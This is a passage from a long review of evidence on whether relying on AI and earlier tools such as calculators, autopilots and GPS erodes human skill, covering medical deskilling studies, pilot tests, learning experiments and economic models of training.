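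Critics also pointed out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long doctors spend inspecting the bowel as they draw the camera out. Doctors with nearly twice the caseload might have hurried, which lowers detection without any loss of skill. But if they spent less time looking because they had come to rely on the AI, the shorter inspections would be part of the harm. Without withdrawal times, nobody can tell whether either happened.

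The third objection is that the secondary outcomes didn't clearly fall, which Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. This is only partly convincing. The number of adenomas found per procedure fell by about 20%, nearly the same relative decline as in the detection rate, though the decline narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas found didn't fall. But these are rare and usually larger, so a doctor who had become slightly less attentive would probably miss small growths first.

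The fall was also very uneven. The five female doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. The women did about a quarter of the procedures but account for roughly two-thirds of the fall, and it is hard to see why AI would harm women's skills more than men's. The doctors with the highest rates in the first period may partly have been lucky, in which case their rates would have dropped even without AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the two centres that started highest and fell furthest.

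In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the result but dispute its meaning. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, professionals practise that part less and focus more on other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. This is plausible, but the Polish study has no data on whether these doctors got better at anything else.

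Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori replied in the same issue as van de Sande and colleagues. They called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said the field needs high-quality studies to find out whether the effect is real. As supporting evidence, they cited the decline in pilots' manual skills with heavy automation and an experiment suggesting that doctors look around the screen less when they use AI. They did not answer the objections about patients, withdrawal times or secondary outcomes, although the original paper had listed the first two as limitations.

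### Later studies of doctors

Mori also worked on a better-designed Norwegian trial. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final rate was about the same as before AI.

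The trial therefore found no lasting loss in either group, but it doesn't rule one out. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The trial also counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, though a lapse in attention would be most likely to matter for smaller ones. The AI made no measurable difference to the experienced doctors' results while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked using it, and doctors who pay little attention to an AI are unlikely to become dependent on it.

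Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided results fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A loss of vigilance might appear during regular use and fade once doctors stop using AI.

A Japanese study fits this explanation poorly. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years. Half of its examination rooms had AI, so doctors moved between working with and without it, much as they did in Poland. Across 4,712 colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with detection rates of 25% or more improved in the rooms without AI, whereas in Poland the centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls.

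Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an otherwise enthusiastic editorial on the study, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Henry and East (2026) also point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. They suggest that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and says that unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely cause. That may well be right, but such differences could also affect the study's other comparisons.

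Evidence from radiology suggests a temporary loss. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, studied three senior radiologists who had used AI for about 26 months to find nodules (small spots) on chest scans. After they stopped using it, the radiologists reread 980 scans that they had first read before they had any AI. They had reported nodules on 37.8% of these scans in the first reading, but reported them on 26.5% in the second. After three months without AI, they read the scans again and reported nodules on 43.2%.

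Because the scans were the same each time, a change of patients can't explain the drop. But the original readings were part of patients' care, while the rereadings were research exercises based on the images alone. A radiologist may not report a tiny spot when no patient is waiting for the result, and most of the change involved nodules of 5 mm or less. The recovery is harder to explain by the change in setting, since both rereadings were exercises, though by the last one the radiologists had seen every scan twice before. Nobody established which nodules were real, so some of the extra ones in the final reading may have been false alarms.

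Another common finding in radiology is that people make mistakes while the AI is on. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity on mammograms fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. This is a serious danger, but it isn't evidence of lost skill, because the same readers might have done well with the AI off.

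Together, the medical studies make it plausible that some doctors temporarily become less vigilant, but none shows that experienced doctors permanently lose a skill.

### Programmers, accountants and office workers

Evidence about working programmers is thinner. Margondai and colleagues found only industry usage data and self-reports, which can't establish whether AI causes experienced programmers to lose skill. A programmer who says that coding without AI now feels harder may be out of practice, or may just be used to something easier.

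The clearest case of forgetting among office workers predates generative AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team looked at accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. After losing access to it, the accountants found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had delegated those tasks much more completely than doctors do when they use AI as a second check during a colonoscopy. The case shows that professionals can lose skills to software, but not how often this happens or how long the accountants would have needed to relearn them.

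Surveys can reach far more people, but they mostly record what people believe about themselves. Scientific American also reports a 2026 survey of American health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey measured how common this worry is but did not test the respondents' skills.

In the most cited survey of office work, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 times they had used generative AI in their jobs. Margondai and colleagues report that respondents who had more confidence in the AI said they did less critical thinking. The survey measured people's self-reported effort on particular tasks, not their ability, and thinking less about a task that the AI handles well can be sensible. It also isn't clear that confidence in the AI caused people to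 think less, since people who dislike checking things may be more inclined to trust it.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, add some objective questions and a six-month timescale, but they surveyed students and staff at one German institute rather than ordinary office workers. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people joined or left between waves. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%.

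Participants also answered four mathematics problems. Their accuracy dropped from 95% on the easiest to 48% on the hardest, where they were far more confident than their results justified. This drop doesn't measure skill loss, because it compares scores on easy and hard problems rather than earlier and later scores. Participants could also use ChatGPT, so the scores don't show what they could do alone. The study had no control group or significance tests. It gives some reason to worry that people can't tell when an AI-assisted answer is wrong, but it can't show whether six months of heavy use made anyone worse at mathematics.

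### Experts who learned from a stronger machine

Professionals kept playing Go and chess after machines overtook the best humans. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016. Professionals soon began to study the moves of similar programs.

Shin and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, then compared this with the effect of the program's own choices. Human moves improved significantly after superhuman AI appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and these new moves got better.

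This doesn't prove that AI caused the improvement, because the whole profession got access to the programs at about the same time, leaving no control group. Players also score higher on this measure when they choose the moves a program would choose, so some of the gain may come from memorizing its openings. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that experts must lose skill when a machine outperforms them.

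In a study published in 2025, Schut and colleagues tested directly whether an AI could teach chess experts. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and looked for ones that human players didn't already use. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so part of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions. The researchers also didn't check whether the concepts helped the grandmasters win games.

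Neither the Go players nor the chess players delegated the skill that researchers were measuring. The rules of competitive play forbid help from a computer, so competition regularly tests how well professionals who study with AI can play without it. Most programmers and doctors face no such regular test. The Go and chess results show that experts can get better by learning from AI, but not what would have happened if the players had let it choose their moves for several years.

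### A trial that could settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which every doctor works for one period with AI and one without, in random order. The Polish study did not randomize the order. In a crossover trial, researchers could compare the unaided results of doctors who had just spent months using AI with those of doctors who hadn't yet started, at the same time of year and with similar patients. Doctors who had already used AI would no longer be a clean control group, because any lasting loss of skill would carry over into their period without it.

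If every procedure were independent, the trial would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of picking up a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. It would actually need more, because results from the same doctor tend to be alike. For the same reason, adding doctors would help more than adding patients. In many observational studies, AI hasn't improved detection in routine practice, so it should be possible to assign some doctors to work without it for a time.

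Detection rates in real patients depend partly on which patients are examined. Researchers could therefore also test every doctor on the same recorded examinations, in which the location of each growth is already confirmed, before the trial and at intervals during it. Radiologists could be tested in the same way with scans, and programmers with faulty code to repair. A test just after the AI is switched off would detect any lapse in attention, and another after several weeks of unaided work would show whether the skill returns. The period with AI should last at least a year, because three months, as in Poland, is too short to detect the slow forgetting that the accountants experienced.

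## What did calculators, navigation aids and autopilots do to human skill?

A trial like that would take years to produce results. But calculators, autopilots and satellite navigation have been in common use for decades, and researchers have tested people on the skills these tools replaced.

### Calculators

A calculator does the arithmetic, but the user still has to decide what to add or divide. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies of calculators in schools. Most of the pupils in these studies were also learning to calculate on paper. Those who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching kept their paper-and-pencil skills, and the average pupil's skills improved. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils. Many children that age are still learning long multiplication and division,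 so the calculator may have replaced practice they needed.

Aimee Ellington's 2003 review of 54 studies found that pupils improved at calculation and problem-solving when calculators were part of both the teaching and the test. Results were mixed on tests that didn't allow calculators, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had hindered pupils' development.

Margondai and colleagues cite both reviews as evidence that calculators improved pupils' skills, which overstates Ellington's result. Only the tests without calculators measure unaided capability, and in her review they support only the weaker claim that calculators did no harm. That is still useful because it comes from a comparison with pupils who learned without calculators. But the reviews covered children whose schools were teaching them arithmetic anyway, so they can't show what happens to an adult who stops doing sums by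 hand for thirty years.

### Autopilots

Airliners automate much more than the steering. The autopilot moves the controls, and when a pilot steers by hand, a display called the flight director shows which way to steer. A flight management computer tracks the aircraft's position and switches to each new stage of the route. Another system monitors the instruments for faults.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different parts of this automation switched off. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience. Their hand-flying was mostly sound, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with everything off. While approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases with the autopilot on, and in 7 of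 48 with both the autopilot and the flight director off, a difference that could easily be chance.

The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Without the flight management computer, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacon, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practised. Nearly all could tune the equipment and reach the beacon. But seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't land has to abandon the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one finished the exercise without a significant error.

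The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't work out what it was in time. Twelve of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, and five of them never checked the other altimeters. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning.

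The study had no earlier scores for comparison, so it can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. Some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest this may be because the training covers only a few familiar faults.

An older experiment does have a known starting point. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them again after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft had barely faded, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight were significantly worse. These pilots had stopped flying altogether, so automation wasn't the cause, but the same kinds of skill were weak in both studies.

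According to Casner and colleagues, such research shaped the rules on how long a pilot may go without flying. The limit is almost two years for flying by sight without passengers, and six months for flying on instruments, which is mentally more demanding. These rules do less to prevent skill loss from automation. The 747 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, so no limit on inactivity would have applied to them, even though they had stopped navigating for themselves. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automation leaves people to take over when they most need such skills.

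### Satellite navigation

A driver using GPS still steers and watches the traffic, but no longer has to work out the route or remember landmarks. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 regular drivers aged 19 to 35 in virtual mazes, where they had to find objects unaided. Drivers who reported more lifetime hours of GPS use noticed fewer landmarks, drew poorer maps of one maze and relied less on the layout of their surroundings.

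The relationships were weak. Lifetime GPS use was significantly related to five of the 11 measures of navigation and accounted for no more than 7% of the variation in any of them. Participants also had to estimate their years of GPS use from memory.

About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on three of the 11 measures. The strongest correlation was −0.68, with a confidence interval of −0.91 to −0.10, so the true relationship could be very strong or close to zero.

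People who navigate badly might use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot reject this explanation because the heavier users didn't rate their own sense of direction any lower. But those ratings were a poor guide to performance in the study. They had no significant relationship with any measure in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse on one of the main tests. The heavier users could still have been worse navigators to begin with, without knowing it. *How is GPS used?* (2024) lists several other studies that link dependence on GPS with weaker spatial abilities, but repeating a correlation of this kind can't show which came first.

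There is better evidence for a narrower effect. Dahmani and Bohbot cite earlier studies in which people who followed GPS along a route learned less about it than people who used a map or had no aid. However, the GPS users may have been as capable as ever of learning the next route.

### Web search

The same distinction applies to the "Google effect", the idea that people don't remember what they can look up. It comes from four experiments that Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published in 2011. In the first, 46 students answered trivia questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. After hard questions they were slower to name the colour of computer-related words, as though the questions had made them think of the internet. In the other experiments, people typed trivia statements into a computer. They remembered fewer statements if they expected the computer to save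 them, and sometimes remembered which folder a statement was saved in better than the statement itself.

The best-known failures to replicate this work concern only the first experiment. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Camerer and colleagues (2018) tested 234 people and found no significant effect (*p* = 0.45 with all their data combined). Sparrow objected that they had repeated words and used outdated ones, such as the names of old search engines. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, changed the design to meet her objections and still found no effect. The results from 89 people were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

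The experiments on memory have replicated somewhat better. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered deleted information better than saved information, but only after a practice round showed them that the computer saved reliably. *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated*, an article from McGill University's Office for Science and Society, points out that the original study had no such round, so it isn't clear why the replication needed one. It makes sense, though, that people would rely only on storage they trust.

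Even at face value, these results aren't evidence that anyone's memory was damaged. The participants forgot particular statements they expected to find again, and nobody tested whether they had become worse at memorizing things when they needed to. The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society magazine, noted that the 2011 memory experiments didn't involve the internet at all, and that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same effect.

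### Computers and phones in later life

*A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults with an average age of about 69. People who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment and a 26% lower rate of cognitive decline over time. If relying on digital devices weakened thinking in general, the damage might be most visible in old age.

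This is strong evidence of an association, but healthy people may find it easier to use technology. Dementia can develop for a decade or more before diagnosis, and someone in its early stages may give up online banking long before seeing a doctor. The studies that followed people over time did so for an average of 6.2 years. The association persisted after adjustment for education, wealth, health and mentally active habits, but many of the studies adjusted for only some of these. According to a later brief, *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (2026), 22 of the studies controlled for health and 15 for socio-economic status. In the brief, Benge and Scullin conclude that technology "likely supports cognitive health". In their original paper, they were more careful and called for further work on which way the causation runs.

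Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem in *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function*, a review of 31 studies. They found that older people who went online for entertainment had about the same cognitive advantage as those who did so for practical tasks or to socialize. If the benefit came from mental exercise, one might expect some kinds of use to help more than others. Similar advantages would also appear if sharper people were more likely to go online, but the studies varied too much to settle the matter.

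Margondai and colleagues treat the research on older adults as an important counterexample to fears about AI. The research is evidence against the idea that using computers causes widespread dementia. But it provides little evidence about delegation, because someone who uses a phone to argue about politics with a relative hasn't handed any thinking to the phone.

### Where the losses fell

| Tool | What it took over | What people still practised | Result without the tool |
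|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Working out sums | Choosing the sum; written arithmetic at school | No general loss, with a possible loss in fourth grade |
| Autopilot and flight computer | Steering, tracking position, spotting faults | Some steering by hand | Steering mostly intact; tracking and diagnosis weaker |
| Satellite navigation | Finding the route | Driving | Slightly weaker spatial memory, cause uncertain |
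| Saved files | Storing particular facts | Remembering where the facts are | Saved facts sometimes forgotten |
| Computers and phones in later life | Varies | Varies | Less cognitive impairment, cause uncertain |

The losses in these studies affect the part of a task that the tool performs, and none of the studies found that people had become less capable in general. Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because the pilots rarely flew without automation but could still do it well. A thoroughly learned physical skill seems to fade less without practice than the ability to keep track of a changing situation.

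Institutions often kept people practicing the skills that these tools could replace. Schools went on teaching written arithmetic after calculators became cheap. Airlines expect pilots to check the flight computer's calculations, and many let them occasionally switch the automation off to stay in practice. No one requires drivers to practice navigating without aids. None of these studies compared the same tool with and without required practice, so it is unclear whether schools and regulators prevented losses of skill or whether differences between the tools explain the results.

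### Does generative AI break the pattern?

Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might affect human skill differently from earlier tools. Those tools stored information or calculated but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI can do the composing too. Someone who pastes a question into a chatbot can receive a finished argument, including a judgement about which considerations matter. Margondai and colleagues also note, following José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, that AI adapts to its user, unlike a calculator. They regard all this as a hypothesis with limited support so far.

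Cockpit automation does some of a pilot's thinking, so the history is less clear-cut than this contrast suggests. A flight management computer determines when the aircraft should turn, and another system checks whether an instrument has failed. Autopilots are therefore a closer precedent for generative AI than calculators are. They are also a less reassuring one, because the pilots struggled most with the thinking that the automation normally did for them.

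Generative AI can also do an unusually wide range of tasks. A pupil who used a calculator in mathematics still had to write history essays unaided, but the same chatbot can do the mathematics, the essay and the programming exercise. Even if each loss of skill is as narrow as in the past, a person who delegates everything could suffer many of them at once.

The usual reply is that people said much the same about writing. *The cost of saving* (2025), a paper on how photographs and screenshots affect memory, cites Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would weaken memory and give people only the "appearance of wisdom". People had similar fears about the printing press. Few people now think literacy made humanity less intelligent, so perhaps today's worries are just as misplaced.

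This is a good reason to distrust predictions of general mental decline, but it doesn't address the argument about composing. Socrates may have been right about memory, since people who can write things down have less need to learn long texts by heart. If so, the loss was worth it, because writing made possible kinds of thinking that nobody could do in their head. But writers still had to compose their own sentences, so literacy gave them more practice at composing, which a chatbot can now do for them. Socrates also complained that readers would seem to know things they had never understood, which fits a student who hands in a chatbot's essay better than it fits most readers of books.

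The experiments on learners suggest that a plain chatbot can hinder some people's learning. For experienced adults, the closest evidence from these earlier tools is a five-hour simulator study of 16 pilots, which had no earlier scores for comparison. Pilots return to a simulator for regular checks, but an office worker who drafts every report with AI gets no such check unless an employer arranges one.

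## Why do some ways of delegating preserve skill and others erode it?

An office worker who has AI draft every report stops practising drafting. Lost practice is the simplest explanation of how delegation erodes skill, but it can't be the only one. The 747 pilots rarely flew by hand and could still do it, and beginners who could have Codex write their Python learned about as much as those who had to write it themselves. Whether delegation erodes skill seems to depend largely on which parts of the work people hand over and what they do with the time they save.

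### Lost practice

In Wu and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiment, people who spent a larger share of their puzzle time working alone before asking for help improved more. The number of times they asked for help made no difference once the researchers controlled for initial ability. One extra minute of solo work in the 20-minute session was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. This association is barely statistically significant, and the researchers did not assign solo time at random, so people who like puzzles may both work alone for longer and learn more.

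A small model, offered purely as an illustration, shows when lost practice matters. Suppose a person delegates a share *a* of the work through which they used to practise a skill. They put a fraction *r* of the freed time back into practising the same skill, and that practice is *q* times as effective as the old kind. If the old amount of practice counts as 1, the new amount is:

practice = (1 − *a*) + *a* · *r* · *q*

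Suppose an analyst delegates 60% of her drafting (*a* = 0.6) and spends half the freed time on writing exercises (*r* = 0.5). If the exercises are 80% as effective as drafting real reports (*q* = 0.8), her practice falls to 0.4 + 0.24 = 0.64 of its old level. If expert comments on every exercise make them twice as effective as drafting (*q* = 2), her practice stays at its old level, 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0.

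The change in practice equals *a* · (*r* · *q* − 1). If skill depends only on effective practice, a person therefore avoids losing skill exactly when *r* · *q* is at least 1. The share delegated affects only the size of the gain or loss. With the poor exercises, delegating 10% instead of 60% would leave the analyst with 0.94 times her old practice. Someone who puts only a quarter of the freed time back into practice would need that practice to be four times as effective as before to avoid a loss, and someone who puts none back always loses practice.

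Some of the trials fit this pattern. The Middlebury students mostly spent the time they saved on the same topic and learned more, whereas the losses among the Chinese secondary students fell mainly on those who finished fastest. But nobody has measured *q* in either setting.

The model treats all practice in a skill as interchangeable, although the pilots' steering declined much less without practice than their ability to diagnose faults. It doesn't account for the possibility that an experienced professional needs far less practice to keep a skill than to acquire it, in which case 0.64 could be plenty. It also omits checking the AI's draft, which takes time and may itself be useful practice. Finally, it follows only one skill. If the analyst spends all her freed hours negotiating with landlords, the model shows a drop to 0.4, even if she becomes an excellent negotiator. Whether that leaves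 her worse off depends on which skill she will need.

### Difficulty, persistence and misplaced confidence

The model also treats *r* and *q* as fixed, but AI can change both, for example by making practice too easy. As Fan explains, people often learn more durably when practice feels harder because they have to recall things, monitor their work and correct their errors. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call such conditions "desirable difficulties". The mixed-up geometry problems that lowered scores during practice and raised them a week later are an example. Difficulty is desirable only when the effort goes into what the person is trying to learn and they have some chance of succeeding.

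AI can remove this kind of effort. In a trial with 117 students by Yizhou Fan and colleagues, students with ChatGPT wrote better essays but monitored their own work less, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness". Their knowledge gains did not differ detectably from those of other students, so the missing effort did no clear harm in that trial.

AI may also make people less willing to persist. Someone used to instant answers may find ten minutes of confusion harder to tolerate and give up on problems they could have solved. Their ability would be intact at first, but it could weaken because giving up sooner means practising less. The evidence that AI reduces persistence is thin, since Liu, Christian and colleagues found a clear effect in only one of their three experiments.

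People may also mistake the AI's competence for their own and see no reason to practise. Fan cites a commentary in *Nature Human Behaviour* that warns of an "AI-induced performance illusion". Wu and colleagues found a similar error when they used people's results from the session with optional help to predict how they would do alone. The predictions were too high by an average of 0.22 correct objects per minute for people who had used the help, and too low by 0.15 for those who hadn't. These statistical predictions show how a teacher or manager could misjudge someone from assisted work, but they don't show that people misjudge themselves.

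### Better feedback and freed time

AI can also make practice more effective, for example through feedback. A student who writes alone can repeat the same mistake for months before anyone points it out. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 354 students in a large undergraduate course. Teaching assistants commented on the essays, in some cases with AI suggestions that the assistants could adopt, edit or ignore. Students who received the AI-supported comments revised their essays better (*d* = 0.50), a difference roughly equal to moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile.

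The students had the comments in front of them as they revised, so the gain is in assisted performance. The result doesn't establish that they would write the next essay better, though better feedback should help with that too. The empathy-coaching trial by Kumar and colleagues is stronger evidence on this point because its participants later used what they had learned without the coach.

Delegation could also free people for harder work. Fan notes that when earlier technologies took over routine mental work, schools moved on to teaching thinking that machines couldn't do. It is less clear what schools would move on to now. In a set of 574,740 student conversations with an AI assistant, students most often delegated creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%), which educators usually rank among the most demanding kinds of thinking. We can't tell from the conversations whether some of those students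 went on to do harder analysis of their own.

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well. The workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the least exposed with relationships and meeting people in person. The researchers estimated exposure from patents, and people may choose not to delegate work they enjoy. But if employers automate whatever AI does well, the time saved won't necessarily go to more interesting work.

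### Designs that keep people thinking

Wu and colleagues suggest that AI systems should delay help, give only partial hints or encourage people to try first. They didn't test these features, but they did randomly vary the price of help, and a higher price is another way to discourage people from asking too soon. People offered expensive help asked for it about half as often as those offered cheap help (3.3 times against 6.7), though the difference passes only a lenient statistical test. When they later worked alone, the expensive-help group took 87 seconds per puzzle, which was about as fast as people who had never had help, and avoided the slowdown seen in the cheap-help group. A small obstacle to asking may therefore prevent some of the harm, at least over an hour of puzzles.

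The evidence on first attempts is less direct. *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (Ahmad, 2025) describes a practice system for a large biology course. Students had to explain each answer and state how confident they were before the AI commented on it. Many then reported using the same habits in their real exams, which is encouraging but relies on their own accounts. Most courses in the 19-university trial also required a first attempt, but the trial couldn't isolate the effect of that requirement.

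The effects of AI help may depend on what the AI draws attention to as well as when it helps. Wu and colleagues cite a chess study by Poulidis and colleagues in which the effects depended on whether the AI told players what to do or directed their attention and left the decision to them.

Feedback on a person's own work has the advantage that the person must do some work first, but students don't always use it. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026), a study of 13,037 students, compared three ways of offering AI support to students who were writing study materials. When the support was optional, students asked for it on only 1% of their drafts. When the system gave feedback automatically, they made about 0.24 more revisions per draft than students with optional support. When it also had them select suggestions to act on, they made 0.60 more. The study was not a randomized trial, and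 revising a draft isn't the same as learning from it. Still, like the Tennessee pupils who ignored their AI tutor, these students show that a well-designed assistant can fail because students don't use it.

Making people do more of the thinking can also backfire. In *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?*, Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 329 students in an introductory design and programming course to one of three kinds of AI feedback for a semester. The students wrote study materials such as multiple-choice questions. Directive feedback proposed fixes, such as a more believable wrong answer. Reflective feedback consisted of questions, such as whether one of the wrong answers stood out from the others. Hybrid feedback combined the two.

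| Feedback | Drafts revised | Average quality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective only | 12.1% | 3.72 |
| Directive | 21.1% | 3.62 |
| Hybrid | 27.5% | 3.75 |

Students who got only reflective questions revised significantly less often than those who got directive or hybrid feedback. The difference between the directive and hybrid groups could easily be due to chance. Fan concludes that feedback can leave novices too much of the thinking as well as too little, and that many of these students couldn't turn the questions into revisions.

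That reading is sensible, but the trial doesn't prove it. Alsaiari and colleagues suggest that some students were overloaded and that others thought about the questions and decided their draft was fine. The quality of the final work did not differ significantly between the groups, and the researchers didn't test what anyone had learned. The trial shows that a prompt to think harder often produces no visible change, so relying on such prompts alone is a problem. A beginner who doesn't know what a believable wrong answer looks like needs to see an example before being asked to reflect on one.

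The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a similar idea for the workplace, proposed by Michael Schrage. He argues that every delegation is also a choice about which kinds of judgement a person will keep practising. His "Reflective Escrow" would hold an AI agent's proposed decision and its reasons until a person had reviewed them. The proposal is theoretical, and the reviews would take time. An employer may also see little point in paying for practice if the worker could take the resulting skill to a competitor.

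### When junior work pays for training

Economists have long studied that last problem, and many professions have a solution to it. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The associate accepts a lower salary in return for learning the trade, and the firm recovers the cost of training before the associate can leave. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate no longer does the work that covered that cost.

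*Training in the Age of AI* (2025), by Garicano and Luis Rayo, models this bargain. AI raises the amount a junior must know to be useful, because they have to outperform it. It may also make fully trained experts more productive. The outcome depends on the ratio of the expert's output to that of a novice who can only just beat the AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. If the expert produces $400 of work an hour and the novice $100, the ratio is 4 and the career is safe. If better AI raises the novice's threshold to $200 and the expert's output stays the same, the ratio falls to 2. Seniors then have less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career path.

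*Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (Martinez, 2026) describes several remedies that follow from the model. Trainees could agree to work for lower pay after training, or governments could offer grants or loans. Rayo prefers that universities teach general principles well enough for graduates to start above the AI's level.

Training can deteriorate even if every junior keeps a job. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which novices learn by working beside experts and end up as skilled as their mentor. When machines take over some junior tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The others find work with weaker experts, learn less, and later become weaker mentors themselves. In the model, output grows each period by a factor of:

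(novices per expert)^θ

where θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. Ide's illustration uses θ = 0.5 and periods of about ten years. With 1.7 novices per expert, output grows by 30% a period. Automation that cuts this to 1.2 novices lowers growth to about 10%. Output jumps by 68% at once, partly because the machines are twice as productive as the novices they replace, but the whole advantage is gone after three periods and the economy falls further behind from then on. Ide chose these numbers to show the mechanism, so they aren't a forecast. The result can also reverse. If AI saves experts enough supervision time, they can run more projects and take on more novices than before.

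*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes entry-level tasks as "the curriculum" through which workers become skilled. In its model, an economy where people can learn a great deal on the job may settle into one of two states. In the first, firms leave many tasks to juniors, who become skilled managers and use AI to create new tasks for the next juniors. In the second, firms automate most or all entry-level work, and few people learn enough to create new tasks. Cheaper AI speeds up learning in the first state and can stop it altogether in the second. Individual firms ignore this effect on learning because the skills are useful to the whole industry. The paper therefore proposes taxing the profits from automating tasks and subsidizing the creation of new ones, since a general tax on AI would discourage task creation as well as automation.

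These last two models rely on some failure in the market, such as trainees who can't borrow to pay for their training. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that automation can lower long-run output even without such a failure. When AI does junior work only slightly more cheaply than people, it lowers junior wages and raises senior wages by about as much. Because people prefer to be paid sooner, fewer choose careers that pay more later, and the economy has fewer experienced workers in the long run. If the cost savings are large, the gain in productivity outweighs this loss.

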